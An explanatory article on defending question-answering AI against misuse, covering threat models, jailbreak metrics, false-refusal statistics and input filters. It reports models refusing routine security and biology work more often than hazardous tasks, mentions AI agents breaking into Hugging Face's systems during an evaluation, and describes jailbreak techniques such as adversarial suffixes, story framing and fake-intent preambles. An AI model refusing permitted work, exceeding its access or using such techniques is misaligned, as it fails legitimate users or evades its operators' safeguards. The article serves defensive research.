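# Defences against adversarial questions to question-answering AI systems

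## Question-answering AI and the people who try to misuse it

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined at length whether people could safely use an oracle more intelligent than any human. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

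People who want to misuse a question-answering AI have to get a harmful answer out of it. Developers have built defences against this, including filters on questions and checks on who is asking.

### How far chat models fit the definition

A chat model without tools comes close to an oracle. A person types something, the system returns text, and nothing further happens until somebody uses that text. Unlike an oracle, though, a chat model takes requests as well as questions, so its "answer" may be a working computer program. Chat models also don't outperform humans in every area, as the 2012 paper assumed an oracle would, although they do in some. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company's Claude Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

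The larger gap comes from what developers attach to the model. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system whose output is code that some environment executes. They use the word "AIOracle" for chatbots, classifiers and agents alike, which is much broader than the 2012 sense. On their account, the same model can be an oracle in one product and the core of an agent in another. An attacker can target only the answer of an oracle. In an agent, the attacker can also reach planning, memory, retrieval, tool use and messages between agents, according to the survey *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026).

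### Two dangers

Most early writing on oracles was about the danger from the machine itself. An oracle with aims of its own could choose its answers to manipulate the people who read them, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss the psychological weaknesses it might exploit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued that any oracle would have such aims. According to a summary on LessWrong, a discussion site on AI and rationality, he reasoned that very few of the things an oracle could believe are correct, so a system that arrives at correct beliefs must contain some process that selects them. That process is an optimiser whose goal is to have correct beliefs. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might try to acquire it, in the extreme case by converting all the matter outside its box into computers. The argument is informal, and its last step is weak because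 a process that picks the best answer using the hardware it has need not also look for ways to get more.

The other danger comes from users, who may try to get the oracle to reveal something its operator means to withhold, such as a method for making a weapon. Preventing the oracle from manipulating people would not help, because even a perfectly truthful oracle with no aims of its own would give a poisoner the same accurate advice it gives a toxicologist.

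Researchers originally designed several restrictions on the answer channel, including low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles, to stop a machine from manipulating its readers. Some of these restrictions may also help prevent misuse by users, because limiting how much information an answer can carry may also keep out detailed harmful instructions.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. One such goal is misuse, which Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines as deliberately getting around the technical restrictions that an AI system's owner has placed on its use. The institute's taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is a standard reference for such terms.

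An attacker usually has the same access as any customer. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), a study of one defence, the attacker can submit any text and see the final outcome, but has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its internal states or the workings of the safety classifier. Security researchers call this "black-box" access. The attacker still learns from a refusal that a particular wording failed. In the survey *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a black-box attacker can read refusals, revise the prompt repeatedly and practise on a substitute model.

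Persistence greatly improves an attacker's chances. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a person who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success, and a person who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, which improves their odds, while a filter that stopped a method once will often stop it again. Still, a test that allows only one try per question poses a much easier problem than the one an operator faces. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, paid people to break an older defence at Anthropic, the participants sent it 695,000 queries.

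The hardest of these assumptions to settle is how much the attacker knows about the defence. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which proposes a filter on prompts, distinguishes between attackers who are unaware of any defence, those who know that one exists, and those who know the exact rule and design attacks against it, which are called adaptive attacks. Its experiments replay a fixed set of attacks, so they measure only the unaware attacker. *AlcaTRAz* is candid about this and claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the rule, but the results are less useful to an operator as a consequence. Developers publish descriptions of their defences, and an attacker can infer a good deal from what a system refuses. It is therefore prudent to assume that the attacker knows the method, if not every setting.

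Many studies narrow the problem further. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) considers only direct, single-turn attacks, in which the user is the attacker and has to succeed with a single prompt. It argues that techniques from this setting carry over to less restricted ones. This holds for attacks, since a prompt that works alone also works inside a longer conversation, but a defence that stops every single-prompt attack may still fail against a request spread over ten prompts.

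This threat model excludes two kinds of attacker. The first hijacks someone else's AI system by planting instructions in a web page or document that the system reads. The second has the model's weights, for example from downloading an open model. This attacker runs the model on their own machine, where the operator can't filter or log its use, and can retrain it to remove any resistance to misuse that its developers built in.

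### Where a defence can act

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers "to prevent users eliciting harmful information or actions from models". The operator of an oracle can intervene at five points.

An operator can defend a question-answering system at several points. An input filter checks each question before the model answers, on the assumption that harmful intent shows in the wording. The operator can also train the model to decline harmful requests, though the training may not extend to phrasings it didn't cover. A classifier can check the answer as the model writes it, or the operator can restrict the answer's form. If the operator can tell which questions came from the same person, that person's history may reveal a harmful project that no single question does. The operator can also take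 identity into account and give verified researchers answers that anonymous users cannot get.

Anthropic's June 2026 release used all five. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company offered one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The company trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, ran classifiers on both requests and outputs, and analysed patterns of misuse afterwards. It wrote that making any AI model fully robust is "probably impossible" and that it expected people to find some ways through. It said it aimed to make those ways hard to find and narrow in effect, and to find the serious ones first.

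### Jailbreaks and how studies count them

A jailbreak is a way of asking that gets past a system's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, and developers fear this kind most. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using the case of a non-expert who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. This person needs detailed help with many separate steps and cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so an occasional lucky answer is of little use. A method that works reliably across the domain in effect gives them the model without its safeguards.

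Each study draws the line for "universal" in its own place:

- Sharma and colleagues set ten questions about weapons and required an answer to every one, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.
- Cunningham and colleagues set eight questions, with half the unguarded model's score as the bar for each. They counted an attack that passed on more than five as a "high-risk vulnerability", and reserved "universal" for one that passed on all eight.
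- Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one of the five domains that they test.

A method that gets past the defences on seven questions out of eight (87.5%) would count as a universal jailbreak in the *Leaderboard* but not in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know the threshold it used.

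The more general measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer. Researchers have to decide what counts as a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues had a language model write a marking scheme for each question, listing the points that a useful answer would contain, and then had a model grade each response against the scheme. If an answer earns five marks out of twelve, the pass mark chosen by the researchers determines whether the attack counts as a success, so rates from studies with different graders are not directly comparable.

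An operator could bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing every question. Villa and colleagues account for this by counting an answer as a failure unless it is both helpful and harmless. The corresponding measure is the false refusal, a harmless question that the system declines or blocks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in the week of the launch, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand the conversation to a weaker model. Anthropic has since fixed that case, which resulted from its deliberate decision to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It had judged that frustrating biologists was better than helping someone make a weapon. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which in Anthropic's own tests cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%.

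Most safeguards of this kind produce a score, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless questions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) chose thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms. They gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic because there is so much of it.

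### The arithmetic of scale

A system that blocks 0.05% of a million exchanges blocks 500. If only 10 of the million are harmful, at least 490 of the blocked exchanges, or 98%, are harmless.

Anthropic reported that its improved classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is a very good rate. (By that definition, the system blocks 500 harmless exchanges plus the 10 harmful ones, and 98% of the blocked exchanges are still harmless.) The first version of the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 3,800 blocks in a million. The figure of 10 harmful exchanges in a million is an assumption for this calculation.

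In general, let *p* be the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful exchanges that the system blocks, and *f* the share of harmless exchanges that it blocks. The proportion of blocks that hit something harmful is then

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on *f*. Doubling the detection rate in the example, from 5 harmful exchanges caught to all 10, only raises that share from about 1% to about 2%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the system could block no more than about one harmless exchange in 100,000, which is 50 times lower than Anthropic's rate. The result also depends on the assumed value of *p*. If 1,000 exchanges in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, two thirds of its blocks would be correct.

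Computer security faced this problem long ago. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson on software that watches a network for intruders. Axelsson argued that such software needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. The 2022 review finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate needs to be.

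Measurements on AI systems show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers agents rather than question-answering systems, but the same statistics apply. One detector in the paper did fairly well on the usual measure, scoring a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. But with its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, and with attacks making up 2% of the traffic, it raised 12 false alerts for every true one. When attacks made up 0.1% of the traffic, only 0.4% of its alerts were true, and the example above assumes harmful exchanges are a hundred times rarer than that. The share of true alerts also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. With attacks at 2%, 11.7% of alerts were true when all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks.

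Whether 98% is acceptable depends on what happens after a block. If the user only loses one answer, or gets it from a weaker model, an operator may well accept 490 mistaken blocks to stop 10 dangerous answers. Suspending the accounts behind all 500 exchanges would be harder to justify, because it would punish 49 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. People also cannot easily separate the harmful exchanges from the harmless ones by hand, because there are too many. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the volume for one service in mid-2025, and a filter that blocked 0.05% of that traffic would block 1.25 million messages a day.

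## Whether a harmful question can be told from a harmless one

To count false refusals, someone must decide which questions are harmless. Some questions, which researchers call dual-use, cannot be correctly labelled harmful or harmless, because a true answer helps both people protecting against harm and people causing it. For example, an explanation of how burglars open a certain window lock is useful to both householders and burglars, and both would ask for it in the same words.

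Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, illustrate the problem with two questions they put to Claude Opus 5.5. They first asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and the model declined. They then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to make them unhappy, and asked what strategies to expect. This time the model listed patterns such as undermining someone in front of others, with examples of how each might sound. A person who wants to upset a coworker can ask the second question and use the list.

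In a third version, they gave the model the second question, said they did not know whether its writer was sincere, and asked for an answer that would help only a sincere writer. The model replied that no answer could do this fully, but that advice written from the target's side came close, such as keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague or manager. This advice does seem better suited to defence than to attack, but it may help a real target less than the list did.

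### The impossibility theorem

To find out whether such a loss is avoidable, Mattsson and colleagues model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs and move at the same time. Being unpredictable often helps in such games, so a strategy is a set of moves with a probability for each. The defender's best strategy guarantees her the highest possible average payoff whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's best strategy sets the lowest possible limit on that payoff whatever she does. In a large game, neither player has the computing power to find their best strategy alone, but the AI does and gives advice.

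The theorem is that the AI cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- In every game, the advice lets the defender work out her best strategy (maximal helpfulness).
- In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out his (less than maximal harm).
- The advice does not depend on who is asking, and both players can read and interpret it.

There is also an assumption about ability: the attacker can solve any problem that the defender can, and can solve systems of linear equations.

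Suppose the advice is good enough for the defender to find her best strategy. The attacker reads the same advice and is at least as capable, so he can find that strategy too. He then works out how each of his own moves would do against it and keeps only those that hold her to her guaranteed payoff. He needs to play these moves at frequencies that make every move in the defender's strategy equally good for her. Those frequencies satisfy a set of linear equations that, in almost every game, has exactly one solution, so solving the equations gives him his best strategy. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that solving linear equations is fundamentally easier than finding either strategy from scratch.

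An ordinary computer can do either task in reasonable time, so the gap in difficulty is narrower than it sounds. The equations are easier in the sense that many processors can share the work. Mattsson and colleagues prove a second version in which the gap is wider. A defender divides guards of different strengths between two sites, and an attacker chooses one site to attack. The best strategies depend on whether the guards can be split into two groups of exactly equal strength, which is very hard to find out when there are many guards. The attacker should choose the first site two thirds of the time if an equal split exists and half the time if it doesn't. He favours the first site when there is a split because a tie there is decided by chance, while a tie at the second site goes to the defender. Once the AI publishes a best plan for the defender, the attacker only has to check whether it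 contains an equal split.

In practice, operators give up some helpfulness, but the theorem does not show how much a defender has to give up. Its first condition requires full help in every game, so an AI that gives even slightly less avoids the contradiction. An AI that stays silent meets the other two conditions, as long as the attacker could not have found his strategy unaided.

### What the AI can safely reveal

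The drawback is easier to see in a second model, in which the two players lack facts rather than computing power. The AI knows the state of the world, while the players know only how likely each state is and trust what the AI tells them.

In one example, a treasure is equally likely to be in either of two places, and an attacker and a defender each search one. If only one of them finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1/2. Without advice, both average 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always finds it. The attacker also finds it half the time, so the defender averages ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4. If the AI tells both players, both find it and get 1/2 each, so the defender does no better than without advice. Public advice can't help her because the only useful fact, the treasure's location, helps the attacker just as much.

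The other example has four equally likely states. In states A and B, only the defender's move matters: one of her two moves earns her 1 and the other 0, and the good move in A is the bad one in B. In states C and D, only the attacker's move matters: one of his two moves leaves the defender with 0 and the other gives her 1, and again the two states are opposites. The defender's average payoff depends on what the AI announces to both players:

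| State | No announcement | State always announced | Only A and B announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Announcing every state helps the defender in A and B and the attacker in C and D, and the effects cancel out. If the AI announces only A and B, the defender wins in those states and the attacker still has to guess in the others, so the defender averages 3/4. In this game, she would do no better if the AI told her everything in private, because she has no use for the information in C and D.

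The two games differ in whether the facts that help an honest asker can be separated from those that help an attacker. Telling a bullied employee to keep notes and talk to a manager resembles announcing state A, because a bully gains little from it. A list of bullying tactics is more like the location of the treasure. An operator would like to answer the first kind of question freely and be cautious only with the second. However, Mattsson and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best public announcements is computationally intractable in general, even for a restricted class of security games. A real AI also does not know the state of the world with certainty.

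### Which real questions fit the theorem

A request for a working demonstration of a flaw in widely used software is a fairly good example of a question that is hard to classify as harmful or harmless. The people who want to break into the software are opponents of the people who run it and are often at least as skilled, and the AI system's operator can learn little from an anonymous account about which kind of person is asking.

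Much of medicine fits less well, because the conflict is not zero-sum. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A drug developer and a poisoner may want the same facts, but helping patients does not in itself hurt the poisoner. An operator can then reasonably weigh the benefit against the danger and answer when the benefit is much larger.

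Dropping the zero-sum premise does not always favour the defender. In another example from Mattsson and colleagues, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an AI, he makes a minor attack and her payoff is 2. With an AI that can truthfully reveal her strength, and does so whenever that helps her, the result depends on her type. If she is strong, the AI reveals it, which deters the attacker and gives her 3. If she is weak, the AI stays silent, but the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls to −3.5. The harm comes from the AI's inability to commit to saying nothing. The operator of a real system can make that commitment by refusing a whole category of questions, whatever the answers would be.

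The assumption about ability fails when the attacker is a novice and the defender an expert, the case that worries many developers most. An answer that a virologist can act on may be useless to somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage on virology-related laboratory protocols. However, many participants in both groups failed to complete the workflow, which weakened the test, and the models showed signs of helping with individual steps. A stronger model would also narrow the gap between novice and expert by explaining what the novice does not understand. Not all attackers are novices, either. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

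The easiest assumption to drop is that the system must give advice after a single message, since a chat model can ask questions back. Mattsson and colleagues suggest asking the worried employee what has already happened and how it felt. A real target should find these questions easier to answer than an impostor would. An impostor can still make up answers, so how much the questions help depends on how hard it is to pretend. Longer conversations also help attackers, who can combine what they learn from many answers.

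The remaining assumption is that the AI knows nothing about who is asking. An operator can change this by checking identities, although a person's profession does not show what they intend. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

What users write about themselves is much weaker evidence than an identity check, because an attacker can write the same thing. Current systems react to it anyway, and in opposite directions:

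- Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, found that three frontier models refused a request and then complied with the same request after a different preamble.
- Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied prompts from students defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation or the competition and 11.6% of the others. Rewording the first group to remove those statements cut its rate to 13.7%.
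- Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, added a line presenting the task as a lab assignment. Claude Opus 5.5 then complied with 37.0% of safe requests instead of 53.4%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's refusals of risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%.

A model that reacts as GPT-5.6 Terra does can be fooled by anyone willing to lie, while one that reacts as Claude Opus 5.5 does penalises people for telling the truth. Linder and colleagues argue for ignoring stated intent and judging the technical content. They would weigh how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much damage that attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such help. The last criterion still requires a guess about the asker, but the guess is based on what people usually want rather than on what this person claims.

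### False refusals in security work

Saebo and colleagues tested ten recent models on 430 tasks involving vulnerable software. Each task came in three forms: find and explain the flaw, demonstrate that it is real, and write an exploit that uses it. Analysis counted as safe and exploits as risky. Demonstrations can help both defenders and attackers, so three security experts scored each one from 1 to 4 according to how far it would take somebody towards a working attack. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as safe. The scores seem to track danger. When one model was given a ready-made demonstration with a score of 4, it wrote the full exploit in 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15.

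Five of the seven closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, refused every risky request. They also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, including all 157 low-risk demonstrations. Saebo and colleagues score each model by adding the share of safe requests it answered to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting 1. A rule of answering every request for analysis and refusing everything else would score 0.733. None of the ten models beat that rule, which does not depend on how dangerous a particular demonstration is. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. Claude Opus 4.8 refused low-risk demonstrations more often (93.0%) than high-risk ones (75.8%).

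The three open-weight models, which anybody can download, rarely refused anything and completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks in the subset with automatic checks. Attackers can use these models, so some of the harm from strict refusals falls on defenders who rely on closed ones. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Frontier models refused to help with critical parts of the response. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, to analyse the data. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that increasingly restrictive models are hampering security teams as they respond to incidents.

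Older evidence comes from ordinary defensive work. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from the student competition, and three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for prompts about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% for analysing malware and zero for reading logs. The hardening rate is surprising because advice on closing a hole would seem to help the defender far more than the attacker. Those refusals look like mistakes rather than errors that the theorem makes unavoidable.

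### False refusals in biology

The same problem arises in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a hidden hazard. One routine task is to design peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task is to produce a protein whose sequence, given in an attached file, is that of a toxin. Nearly all of the 16 combinations of model and supporting software tested refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

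The two rates were also correlated across systems, at 0.91. This suggests that alarming words triggered the refusals, rather than the biology, especially as most refusals came from the provider's filters before the model had reasoned about the task. Wintermute and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping obvious warning terms out of the hazardous tasks, and they do not think a model must accept every routine task. Even so, when a filter blocks work on an antivenom but allows an order for the toxin, checking the contents of the file could prevent the error.

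Models handle simpler questions better. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models 144 questions that they judged safe, and most of the models answered more than 98%. The exceptions were mainly Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, the highest rate of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the safe ones. Its false refusals clustered in topics close to dangerous ones, such as general questions about virology or biosafety. A model can, however, refuse more dangerous questions without refusing many more safe ones. Between two runs a few weeks apart, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of safe questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points.

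Models also differ widely in how often they refuse the same requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or one from a toxin or tightly regulated organism. Across these requests, refusal rates for 19 models ranged from under 1% to about 95%. Grok 4.20 distinguished best between the harmless and the most sensitive targets but ranked only seventh for refusals overall, so a high refusal rate is not a sign of good judgement. A model that distinguishes between targets may still misjudge danger, since a protein that binds to a toxin may well be a treatment for it.

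Working scientists can find it hard to predict whether a model will refuse a question. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes a question about removing human DNA from clinical samples so that sequencing can find the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered. This is only one question, but a colleague who is an expert in the method wrote it and graded the answers, giving two of the open models the best marks.

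Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless questions. Even after narrowing Claude Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it kept blocking virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Anthropic repeats this caution for Fable 5.1 and warns security professionals to expect frequent switches to a weaker model.

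All of these figures depend on who labelled the questions. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs a request for a nerve-agent protocol with one for aspirin, so a model can pass that test without facing a dual-use question. The model safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) for now covers only harms with no legitimate use and leaves out areas where context matters a great deal. Marshall and colleagues include dual-use research, but they count general methods of virus engineering as something a model should refuse to the public, so turning away an unverified virologist counts as a success. Specialists also disagree on the labels. When Saebo and colleagues compared their experts' scores for the same software demonstration, two experts disagreed about whether it was safe or risky about one time in six.

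## Filtering the question before the model sees it

An input filter has limited information because it must judge a question before the model answers it. Developers use such filters because they are cheap and quick to change. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that a company can filter out a new jailbreak without retraining the model.

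Every filter relies on a measurable difference between harmful and harmless questions. Many designs from 2023 and 2024 based that difference on one type of attack, in which a program searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful question. The string usually looks like gibberish. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, cite success rates of up to 84% for strings of only 20 tokens (words or word fragments), even on models whose weights the attacker could not see.

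### Perplexity thresholds

The simplest filter measures how surprising a question is. A language model reads the text and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with *n* tokens is then

exp(−(1/*n*) × the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities).

Perplexity measures how improbable a question's tokens are under a language model. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. A perplexity filter blocks any question that scores above a threshold, on the assumption that attacks are statistically unusual.

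Machine-made attack strings often have high perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a language model. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas, who found that nearly 90% of the strings from one well-known attack program had a perplexity above 1,000. A perplexity threshold alone also flags unusual but harmless text, so Alon and Kamfonas added a classifier that takes the question's length into account. They acknowledged that their method misses jailbreaks written by people, which read like ordinary prose. Attack programs have also adapted, and Kumar and colleagues point to newer ones that produce natural-looking strings.

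### Changing the question and taking a vote

A second family of defences assumes that small changes to an attack's text will stop it working. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed some of the characters in machine-made strings that had worked against two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. With some kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters cut the attack success rate to below 1%.

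One defence makes several copies of each question and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy. The model answers every copy, and a separate check decides which answers are harmful. If more than half are harmful, the system returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, it returns one of the rest. This is a strange rule for an operator who trusts the check, since it could be used to withhold every harmful answer. The voting makes more sense as a way to study how fragile an attack is.

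Robey and colleagues also give a formula for how often the defence works. Let α be the probability that the random changes break the attack in one copy, and let *N* be the number of copies. The defence succeeds when at least half of the copies come out safe, which has the probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time, compared with 80% for a single copy. With α = 0.3, it succeeds only 15% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. The vote therefore strengthens whichever outcome is already more likely, and extra copies help only against attacks that the changes usually break.

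To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that each attack string works if fewer than *k* of its characters change and always fails if *k* or more do. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested this assumption on the same two models with two kinds of attack. If it were true, the attacks' success rates should fall to zero once the defence changes enough characters, but they did not. The paper uses a weaker assumption, that an attack keeps some small probability of working after the changes. The defence's guaranteed success rate falls as that probability rises.

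Running ten copies also takes ten times as much computing, and the changes make the model somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) attributes this loss to the random characters and replaces them with rewordings that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. A similar method, self-denoised smoothing, hides some of the words, has the model fill in the gaps, and then takes a vote.

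### Erasing the end of the question

Kumar and colleagues offer a firmer guarantee with a procedure called erase-and-check. It uses an ordinary filter that labels text harmful or safe. It runs this filter on the whole question, then on the question without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to *d* tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system blocks the question.

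Suppose the limit is 20 tokens and an attacker adds 14 tokens of gibberish to the end of a 30-token harmful question. The procedure checks the full 44-token text and its 20 shortened versions, 21 in all. The version without the last 14 tokens is the plain harmful question. If the filter recognises it, the attack fails, whatever the 14 tokens were and however the attacker found them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens, and the same 21 checks cover all of them.

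The guarantee, stated exactly, is that for harmful questions *P* drawn from any distribution,

E[erase-and-check(*P* + *a*)] ≥ E[filter(*P*)] for every added string *a* of at most *d* tokens,

where both functions give 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe", and E is the average over the questions. In other words, the procedure catches at least as large a share of the questions with added strings as the filter catches of the plain ones. Unlike the formula for SmoothLLM, this needs no assumption about how fragile the string is. It holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

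Kumar and colleagues trained a small classifier that recognised all 120 harmful questions in its test set. Adding strings of 20 tokens designed to fool the classifier made it label all of them safe. With full erase-and-check around the classifier, the guaranteed detection rate was 100%. With Llama 2 as the filter instead, the rate was 92% on 520 questions. The 100% rate comes from only 120 questions, drawn from the same collection as the classifier's training data. Even for questions like these, a filter with a true miss rate of about 2% could catch 120 in a row.

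A harmless question has to pass all 21 checks. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the system would block 19% of harmless questions. In practice, the versions of a question resemble each other, so false alarms tend to coincide. Kumar and colleagues also trained the small classifier on shortened harmless questions, and it passed about 98% of harmless questions. Llama 2 passed 97%. The resulting false refusal rates, about 2% and 3%, are 40 to 60 times the 0.05% that Anthropic reported for its improved classifiers on real traffic, although the questions were different.

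The procedure has to check far more versions of a text when the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. For a text of 100 tokens, it has to check 1,811 versions to cover one unbroken string of up to 20 extra tokens, but 166,751 to cover up to three scattered ones. With a limit of six scattered tokens, the small classifier took 28 seconds per question. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens. They tested faster variants of the procedure that skip most of the checks. One of these checked a random 30% of the shortened texts and still caught over 90% of attacks, but it comes with no guarantee.

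Two limits remain however much computing power the operator uses. First, the guarantee depends on the filter classifying the plain question correctly, so a dual-use question that it classifies as harmless will pass with or without an added string. Second, the attacker may disguise the request through its wording instead of adding a string, for example by presenting it as a scene in a story. Deleting words from the end then doesn't leave a plain harmful question for the filter to detect.

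### Rewriting the question

Other systems rewrite the question once, without a vote. *AlcaTRAz* adds punctuation marks at chosen points, assuming that this disrupts attacks more than it disrupts ordinary questions. An evolutionary search chose the points and the marks. It started with 50 random rules, then kept, combined and altered the better ones over 105 generations. The resulting rule needs no access to the model's internals, and the study applied it unchanged to 33 open models and 22 types of attack.

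A judge model scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance. The defence lowered the most common score for attacks from 10 to 2, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. But some attacks still got answers with very high scores. The harmless questions were also short and general, so we can conclude little from the results about questions that contain computer code, where a stray bracket can change the meaning.

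*DoubtProbe* tests a question by rewriting it. One model breaks the question down into a structured outline, another reconstructs the question from the outline alone, and a third looks for important content missing from the reconstruction. This relies on the assumption that when a harmful request is disguised by scattering it across a complicated prompt, some of the content will be lost in the rewriting. A blunt harmful question is easy to reconstruct, so a separate check is used to detect harmful meaning in the original.

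Across its tests, *DoubtProbe* cut the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 3.3%. It worked best on requests disguised as programming tasks, where the rate fell from 15.2% to 0.1%. On a broader set of jailbreaks, the rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0%. The system also blocked about 2% of harmless questions.

### Trained guard models

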